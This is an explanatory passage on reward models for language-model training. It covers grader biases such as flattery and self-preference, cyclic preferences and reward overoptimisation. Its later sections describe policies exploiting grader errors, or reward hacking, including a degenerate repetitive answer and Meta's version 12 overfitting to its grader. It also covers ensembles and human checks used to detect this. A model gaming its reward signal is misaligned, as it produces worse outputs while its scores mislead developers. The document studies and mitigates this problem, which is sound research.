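The evidence on whether writing a critique helps is indirect. The three general-purpose language models in the same study preferred the flattering response in roughly 75% to 85% of cases, so being able to write a judgement doesn't by itself prevent this preference. But these models differ from the scalar graders in size and training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of a critique. A direct test would have one grader score the same answers with and without writing a critique, after the user has suggested a wrong answer. A critique would be most likely to help if the grader worked out its own answer before reading the user's.

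### A preference for familiar writing

When a language model labels the training pairs, its stylistic preferences become part of the standard the grader learns. If the model picks the response closer to its own style in 60% of pairs that people consider equally good, the grader can learn to score that style higher every time, as it does with length. The grader's accuracy on held-out pairs from the same source will still be high, because those labels favor the same style.

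Fein and colleagues looked for traces of this in scalar graders. For each of ten language models, they calculated how probable each of 4,800 responses to real users' prompts was under that model, compared with its typical probability under the other nine. A high value means the text resembles that model's writing in particular. They then measured the rank correlation between these values and each grader's scores. The average size of the correlation was only 0.08 to 0.12, but every grader had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative, with particular models.

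These correlations don't prove a bias, because if one model writes better answers than the others, responses that resemble its writing deserve higher scores. The study had no human judgements of the same responses to separate style from quality. It also measured familiarity with ten different models, so a preference for the grader's own family would be only part of what it measured. Fein and colleagues cite Malik and colleagues' finding that graders rank responses from their own base model's family slightly higher on average.

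They class this sensitivity as a bias that a simple linear correction can't be expected to remove. Changing the data is more promising. If both responses in a pair come from the same model, its style can't predict the label, although differences in length or tone still can. Human labels on a sample of the pairs would show whether the labelling model favours responses from particular models. The Skywork team corrected a bias of this kind with a fixed adjustment of 0.1 points, but only for the one model where they had noticed it.

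Critiques can make the problem worse because they are a second way for a judge to pick up another model's taste. Mahan and colleagues found that imitating GPT-4's critiques made a judge less accurate than it was before training. They did not measure self-preference, so it is uncertain how much of the drop came from copied taste. A judge that learns from its own critiques avoids copying another model's style but has no outside check on its preference for familiar phrasing.

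### When people want different things

Suppose 60% of raters want brevity and 40% want detail, and each rater gives each of three responses to the same prompt a score out of 10.

| Response | Brevity raters (60%) | Detail raters (40%) | Average rating | Bradley-Terry score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 9 | 2 | 6.2 | 0.27 |
| Medium | 7 | 7 | 7.0 | 0 |
| Long | 3 | 9 | 5.4 | −0.27 |

In every comparison, 60% of the raters choose the shorter response. If each comparison occurs equally often, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives the scores in the last column. These scores predict that the short response beats the medium one 57% of the time and the long one 63% of the time. Both figures differ from the actual 60% because the formula can't represent three comparisons that all end 60 to 40 in favor of the shorter response.

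Best-of-N with these scores gives everyone the short response, including the 40% who rate it 2. A grader trained on the ratings would choose the medium response, which nobody rates highest but everybody finds good. The comparisons lose this information because they record which response each person prefers but not by how much. Neither choice is a mistake by the grader, because serving the majority and finding a compromise are different aims. The developer chooses between them, often unknowingly, by choosing the kind of label.

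A score also doesn't show why a result is close. The small gap between the short and medium responses could mean that two groups strongly prefer opposite responses, or that everyone is nearly indifferent. A soft label of 0.6 records that one response got 60% of the votes, but not who cast them.

A reward model can instead predict a distribution of ratings. It outputs a probability for each possible rating, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the rating a person chose. For the short response, it should learn to predict a 9 with 60% probability and a 2 with 40%. The developer can see from the two peaks that no rater gave a score near the average of 6.2. But careless raters also spread the ratings out, so the developer can't tell from the distribution alone whether the raters belong to different groups.

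The grader can instead take information about the rater as an additional input *u*, such as a stated wish for short answers or a summary of the person's earlier choices:

loss = −log sigmoid(score(chosen, u) − score(rejected, u))

In the example, a grader without *u* can match at most 60% of the choices, while one that is given each rater's group could match all of them. For a new user with no history, the developer still has to average over the groups or ask the user. A grader that uses *u* also makes it easier to flatter people, because a record of what someone likes includes the opinions they like to hear.

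Both designs need data that many projects don't collect or don't keep. Arena collects only one vote per comparison, and HelpSteer3's cleaning procedure removes many cases where people may have stable but different preferences.

### Preferences that form a cycle

A Bradley-Terry model gives each response a single score, so the order it implies is always transitive. A group's majority preferences can be intransitive even if each rater is consistent. Suppose a third of raters rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two-thirds then prefer A to B, two-thirds B to C, and two-thirds C to A. The best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three responses the same score and predicts a 50% chance of either response being preferred in every comparison.

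Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, describe a general preference model that can represent such cycles. It gives each response a list of numbers instead of a single score. In the simplest version, every response has two numbers, *x* and *y*, and the predicted preference for A over B is

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(x_A y_B − y_A x_B)

Swapping A and B changes the sign of the expression, so the two probabilities add up to 1. If *y* is 1 for every response, the expression becomes x_A − x_B, which is the ordinary Bradley-Terry gap. But if the three responses lie at equal distances around a circle of radius 1, the expression is 0.87 for A over B, B over C and C over A, so the first response in each of these pairs wins 70% of the time. The network still processes each response only once, and combining the numbers for every pair takes little computation.

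Zhang and colleagues tested this on four artificial sets of cyclic preferences built from UltraFeedback. In one, honesty beats truthfulness, truthfulness beats helpfulness, and helpfulness beats honesty. The general model predicted 100% of the comparisons correctly, and Bradley-Terry models predicted 50% to 63%. A transitive order can get at most two of the three comparisons in a cycle right, so the Bradley-Terry models could have reached at most about 67% if all three were equally common. The experiment shows that the general model can represent cyclic preferences, but it does not measure how often real preferences form cycles.

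On RewardBench, the general model scored 82.3% with a 2-billion-parameter base model, while Bradley-Terry scored 74.9%. With an 8-billion-parameter base, the gap was smaller, at 91.9% to 90.6%. These are the best results among several list lengths, which slightly favours the general model. RewardBench isn't designed around cycles, so the gain may come from the more flexible output layer rather than from better handling of cycles.

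The model can also weight its dimensions differently for each prompt, for example to emphasise creativity for a story. It doesn't take the rater into account, so it predicts what the crowd will choose, not what a particular person wants. Reinforcement learning still needs one number per response, which Zhang and colleagues obtain by averaging the response's preference scores against a group of other responses. In a perfectly balanced cycle, every average is zero and the policy gets no training signal, which is reasonable when no response is best.

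### A test for the cause of a disagreement

A developer who suspects a bias can find its cause by comparing new human judgements with the training labels and the grader's scores:

1. **Make pairs that differ in one feature.** Rewriting both versions, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did, keeps traces of the rewriting from favouring one of them.
2. **Have the same people judge many of the pairs.** About 20 people per pair, with some pairs shown twice, are enough to see whether individuals are consistent.
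3. **Measure the preference in the training labels.** Among training pairs in which only one response has the feature, count how often the labels favour it.
4. **Average the grader's predicted probabilities.** Counting its choices would make a faithful grader look biased, since a predicted probability of 60% produces the same choice every time.

The table shows invented results for a grader that gives responses with jargon an average 80% chance of winning.

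| People who prefer jargon | Training labels that favour jargon | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| 15%, with little difference between people | 20% | Error of the grader |
| 15%, with little difference between people | 80% | Copied bias |
| 50%, and each person is consistent across pairs | 50% | People are split, and the grader exaggerates one side |
| 50%, and people change their minds on repeated pairs | 50% | People have no clear preference, and the grader has invented one |

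The grader's bias toward jargon may also come only partly from the labels. If the labels favoured jargon in 55% of cases, the grader would have learned a slight bias from them, and most of the remaining bias would have originated in the grader.

Three votes per pair are too few to show reliably which version most people prefer. If 60% of people prefer one version, the majority of three voters will prefer the other 35% of the time, so a grader that always sides with the larger group would seem to be wrong in more than a third of such pairs. This may explain some of the 39.4% disagreement that Bharadwaj and colleagues measured. Even with 21 voters, the majority would prefer the other version about 17% of the time, which is why the test uses shares of votes rather than majorities.

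A developer can test whether a bias came from the labels by balancing the training pairs so that the feature no longer predicts the label, then retraining the grader from the same starting point. If the preference disappears, as it did for length in Singhal and colleagues' Stack Exchange grader, the labels were the main cause. If it remains, as it did for their synthetic dialogues, the cause may be other features that correlate with the balanced one, or a preference the base model already had.

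## What happens when a language model is trained against the grader

A grader can do well on held-out pairs and still produce a bad policy. Its accuracy is an average over the test pairs, whereas best-of-N and reinforcement learning favor responses with unusually high scores. Some of these responses are good and others are overrated by the grader, and a harder search finds more of both. Reinforcement learning also changes what the policy writes, so the grader soon has to score text unlike anything its annotators compared.

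### How selection finds the grader's errors

Suppose the quality of a model's responses to a prompt follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 point. The grader's score is the quality plus a random error with the same distribution. This grader ranks 75% of random pairs correctly, which would be a good result on many sets of human labels. The table shows what best-of-N selects on average.

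| N | Score of the selected response | Its true quality | Chance that a one-in-a-thousand response is among the N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1% |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.4% |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.6% |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 63% |

Half of the selected response's score is error, even though the errors average zero over all responses. This overestimate doesn't by itself lower quality, which still rises with N because the errors in this example are equally large for every kind of response.

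Harm comes from the grader's rare, large errors. Suppose one response in a thousand contains a phrase that the grader overrates by 10 points. Only about 0.2% of random pairs include such a response, so the flaw barely affects measured accuracy. But if the grader picks the best of 1,000 responses to each prompt, the phrase turns up for 63% of prompts, and a response containing it nearly always wins. Reinforcement learning can reinforce the error with fewer samples per prompt. With eight rollouts per prompt, the phrase appears for about one prompt in 125. If the other seven responses have similar scores, GRPO gives the overrated one an advantage of about 2.6, which makes the phrase more common in later rollouts.

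### The summarisation curves of 2020

OpenAI measured this effect with human judges in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. Its policies received the grader's score minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

reward = score − β × log(probability under the policy / probability under the starting model)

If the policy has become 20 times as likely as the starting model to write a certain summary, the logarithm of that ratio is about 3 and the penalty is about 3β. The average of this logarithm over the policy's own outputs is the KL divergence between the two models. The penalty keeps the policy's outputs varied and close to the kind of text the grader was trained on.

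The team trained policies with different values of β against an early version of its reward model, and labellers compared the policies' summaries with human-written ones. Labellers liked the summaries more after light optimisation. With further optimisation, their preference fell well below what the reward model predicted, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with their choices.

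ROUGE is an older measure that counts the words a summary shares with a reference. In a best-of-N test, choosing summaries by ROUGE made quality peak earlier and at a lower level than choosing them with a reward model. ROUGE agreed with labellers on about 57% of comparisons between summaries from the supervised models, but on only about 50% for policies trained on human feedback. The final reward models agreed with labellers on 62% of comparisons between the trained policies' summaries. Quality therefore eventually falls when a model is optimised against a learned grader, but later than it does with a simple formula.

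### The formulas of 2022

Measuring many such curves with human judges would be expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller graders on pairs it had labelled, then treated its scores as the true quality of the responses.

They measured the amount of optimisation as *d*, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. For best-of-N, the usual formula for the divergence is

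KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

This gives 1.8 for 16 samples and 5.9 for 1,000. The improvement in the gold score then followed two simple curves:

best-of-N: improvement = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: improvement = d × (α − β × log d)

Here α describes the initial benefit of optimisation, and β describes how quickly the grader's errors reduce that benefit. This β is unrelated to the β in the penalty. Both constants come from fitting the curves to data, separately for each method.

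The best-of-N curve peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the improvement peaks at 1 point when *d* = 2, or about 150 samples, and falls to 0.8 at 12,500 samples. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at *d* = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. The divergences at the two peaks aren't comparable, because reinforcement learning usually moves much further from the starting model for the same improvement.

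A developer can't use the formulas to find where true quality peaks for a new grader without some measurements of it, because the grader's scores keep rising after that point. Larger graders and more training data reduced overoptimisation in these experiments but did not eliminate it.

### Validation loss and ensembles

In 2023, *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* reproduced the main results with openly available models. The gold model had 7 billion parameters and most of the graders had 44 million. The paper also tested versions with a quarter of the labels reversed, to imitate disagreement between annotators.

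Five graders trained on the same clean labels differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their data, and their validation losses differed slightly. Best-of-N selection with the highest-loss grader did not lead to overoptimisation, while selection with some of the lower-loss graders did. A slightly lower loss on held-out pairs is therefore a poor reason to trust a grader under optimisation, though five graders with such small differences are not enough to show that validation loss is useless.

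The team then combined the five scores in three ways. The table applies them to two invented responses.

| Response | Five scores | Mean | Lowest score | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.2, 6.1 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Second | 2.3, 2.4, 2.4, 2.4, 2.5 | 2.4 | 2.3 | 2.4 |

The mean favours the first response because one grader overrates it, while the other two rules favour the second. In best-of-N with up to 12,500 samples, neither of those two led to overoptimisation, but the mean did when labels were noisy. All three beat the average single grader, by up to about 75% in gold score with noisy labels. In a direct comparison, the ensembles' answers won on about 58% of prompts, a more modest advantage than the 75% figure suggests.

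For reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules also needed a small KL penalty of 0.01. A single grader needed a penalty of 0.2 to prevent overoptimisation, and a penalty that large noticeably limited the policy's improvement. Policies trained without enough restraint failed in obvious ways. When asked for the airport closest to Seattle, one named it and then repeatedly wrote that it was a major hub for a variety of airlines.

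An ensemble helps only where its members disagree. Five graders trained on the same labels can all overrate long answers, in which case even the lowest score is too high. Eisenstein and colleagues found that language models exploited errors less when trained against an ensemble, but did not stop, because all its members shared some errors.

### What later work adds

Work from 2025 and 2026 supports the finding that a grader's accuracy is an incomplete guide to how well it trains a policy, and adds that the right grader depends on the policy. Malik and colleagues found that accuracy on RewardBench 2 tracked best-of-N results well, but an accurate grader could still train a poor policy when the two came from different base models. According to Hu and colleagues, *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) found a notable gap between graders' benchmark results and their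 usefulness in reinforcement learning. In Raychev and colleagues' story-writing experiments, the more accurate of two checkpoints of the same judge trained the weaker policy.

These results don't all demonstrate overoptimisation. A policy can also turn out badly because the grader gives it too little to learn from.

### Spread and noise

GRPO learns from differences between the scores of responses to the same prompt, so the grader has to score those responses differently. Some of the variation in scores reflects quality, and the rest is noise. When CE-RM scores the same response repeatedly under the same criteria, its scores have a variance of about 0.18. If the true quality of a group of responses has a variance of 0.25, then 58% of the variance in their scores reflects quality. Averaging four evaluations of each response raises this to 85%, assuming their errors are independent.

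If the responses are nearly equal in quality, with a variance of 0.01, the share of variance in a single evaluation's scores that comes from quality differences falls to 5%, and GRPO's normalisation magnifies mostly noise.

Nie and colleagues report that Meta trains its chat characters on prompts whose responses have low or widely varying scores. A wide spread can mean that the model has a lot to learn from a prompt, or that the grader is inconsistent on that kind of prompt. Scoring a few responses twice would distinguish the two.

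### Counting wins instead of reading probabilities

When a generative grader writes a critique before its verdict, the verdict's probability is usually close to 0 or 1, so it provides little usable difference between good responses. In August 2026, Wang and colleagues proposed Ranking-based Reward Construction (RRC), which uses only a pairwise judge's verdicts, not their probabilities. In the simplest form of RRC, the judge compares each response to a prompt with the others, and a response's reward is proportional to its number of wins.

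The next table compares the two kinds of reward for four invented responses.

| Response | Probability reward | Advantage | Wins | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | 0.60 | 3 | 1.34 |
| B | 0.98 | 0.58 | 2 | 0.45 |
| C | 0.97 | 0.55 | 1 | −0.45 |
| D | 0.02 | −1.73 | 0 | −1.34 |

With probabilities, the policy learns to avoid D but hardly learns which of the other three is best, whereas counting wins separates all four. If the verdicts form a cycle, RRC searches for the ranking that contradicts the fewest votes.

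Wang and colleagues want rewards to reflect how much better one response is than another, but win counts only partly do this. If the pairwise verdicts are consistent, four responses get 3, 2, 1 and 0 wins whether they differ greatly or hardly at all. The method makes rewards finer-grained by assuming the ranks are equally spaced.

A second version compares each response with a fixed set of responses from a reference policy, called anchors. A response's reward is the number of anchors it beats, so two similar responses can get the same reward. But the policy may improve until its responses beat every anchor, and then all rewards are equal. Anchors also don't always save computation. Comparing 8 responses with 8 anchors takes 64 judgements, while comparing the 8 responses with one another takes 28.

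The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy that reasons before answering, trained with 8-billion-parameter graders.

| Reward | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v2 | MMLU-Redux | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 27.4 | 6.4 | 55.4 | 38.8 |
| Scalar model | 33.2 | 7.4 | 52.7 | 42.0 |
| Probability of the verdict | 35.8 | 7.8 | 51.4 | 41.2 |
| Wins against other responses | 38.7 | 9.0 | 55.1 | 46.4 |
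| Wins against anchors | 39.4 | 11.0 | 55.4 | 47.8 |
| Wins against anchors, eight votes each | 41.3 | 11.2 | 56.9 | 48.6 |

The scalar and probability rewards improved chat results but lowered accuracy on MMLU-Redux, a test of knowledge. The rankings avoided most or all of that loss. Some of their advantage may come from extra comparisons, since the probability method compares each response with only one reference. Results also improved with more anchors, but levelled off or fell slightly at 256.

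### Judging graders by their policies

Hu and colleagues compared three graders directly by training the same policy, Qwen3-8B, with each one, using 50,000 prompts and 250 training steps. The graders were their own CE-RM, a version of CE-RM that writes separate criteria for each response, and CompassJudger-1, a pointwise judge eight times the size of CE-RM. A language model scored the resulting policies on Arena-Hard, with a correction for style.

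| Grader | Rollouts per prompt | Arena-Hard v0.1 | v2, hard prompts | v2, creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66.5 | 9.8 | 14.4 |
| CompassJudger-1, 32B | 8 | 74.7 | 13.6 | 39.4 |
| Separate criteria, 4B | 8 | 72.1 | 13.5 | 39.9 |
| CE-RM, 4B | 8 | 77.6 | 18.2 | 49.1 |
| CE-RM, 4B | 4 | 75.7 | 16.3 | 42.9 |
| CE-RM, 4B, average of four evaluations | 4 | 78.3 | 17.6 | 48.0 |

Averaging four evaluations helped about as much as doubling the number of rollouts, which is consistent with noise limiting what the policy could learn. Shared criteria helped during training, as they had on the grader benchmarks.

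Benchmark accuracy only roughly predicted these results. CE-RM was about 21 points more accurate than CompassJudger-1 on the five grader benchmarks, but the policy trained against it scored only 3 points higher on Arena-Hard v0.1. The creative writing scores should be treated with caution because no people rated the texts. The trained 8-billion-parameter policy scored 49.1, while the untrained Qwen3-14B scored 24.7, and the gap may reflect both better writing and a style that language-model judges score highly. The comparison also did not include a scalar grader.

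Song and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B separately with feedback from four graders: IRPM, Skywork's 27-billion-parameter scalar model, and two pairwise judges, RM-R1 and the Reward Reasoning Model (RRM, unrelated to the retraining method with the same initials). They measured accuracy on parts of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. Training with IRPM raised accuracy from 47.9% to 54.0%, a larger gain than with the scalar model or RRM. With four IRPM evaluations per response, accuracy reached 56.6%, which was higher than with RM-R1.

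IRPM also needed less compute than the pairwise judges. It makes 8 judgements for eight rollouts, while RRM makes 32 because it compares each rollout with four others. IRPM took 22 hours longer to train than RM-R1 but shortened reinforcement learning by 61 hours, because scoring took 210 seconds per step instead of 560. The scalar model was the fastest. Song and colleagues say the four-evaluation version has the same computing budget as the pairwise judges, so the lead over RM-R1 and the time saving probably come from different settings.

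A 14-billion-parameter policy trained with IRPM's scores reached 65.0% multiple-choice accuracy, close to the 66.6% achieved by training with the correct answers. The experiment shows that IRPM's scores favoured correct reasoning strongly enough to teach it to the policy. However, developers who have an answer key can train with it instead. Multiple-choice accuracy also doesn't measure human preference, so the result doesn't show how IRPM would train a policy for a task such as writing a condolence note.

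### Monitoring a real system

A developer can't detect overoptimisation from the grader's own scores, so they need another measure during training. The most reliable one is to have people regularly compare a sample of outputs from the current policy with outputs from an earlier one. With 400 comparisons on different prompts, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points, small enough to detect when the grader gives the current policy a 70% win rate but people are evenly split. The developer can also train the next grader on these comparisons, because they cover the kind of text the policy now writes.

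Disagreement among the graders in an ensemble is a cheaper warning sign than human labels. In the 2023 ensemble experiments with clean labels, the variance among the five graders' scores nearly tripled when the policy trained on their mean score. This measure doesn't detect errors that all the graders share, so it can't replace human labels.

Meta's CharacterFlywheel, which Nie and colleagues describe, builds these checks into a repeated cycle. After releasing a chat model, Meta collects new conversations, has annotators compare responses, trains new graders, and uses them to train the next model. Meta produced 15 versions of the model this way. The pointwise grader supplies the rewards, and both it and a pairwise grader evaluate the new model on held-out conversations. Meta also tracks features such as length, emoji and stock phrases, and tests each new model on a random share of users for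 a week.

Version 12 showed why several measures are necessary. The graders rated it above its predecessor on 70.7% of prompts from user traffic, but on only 43.7% of prompts from internal testers. Successful versions had typically reached 50% to 65% on user traffic. In the live test, engagement breadth hardly changed and engagement depth fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that the policy had overfitted to the grader.

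Meta now treats a large difference between the two win rates as a warning, and aims for a grader win rate of about 60%, with a ceiling of 65%. The next three versions kept to these limits and engagement rose again, although engagement is not the same as quality. The evidence for the ceiling comes largely from one failure, and a different grader or product would need its own ceiling.

Meta's second grader may share errors with the first that the policy can exploit, because both started from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model and learned from the same preference data. A grader with a different base model and labels from other annotators would be a more independent check. It should also not be used in training or for frequent choices between checkpoints, because repeated selection by its scores would gradually favour its errors too.
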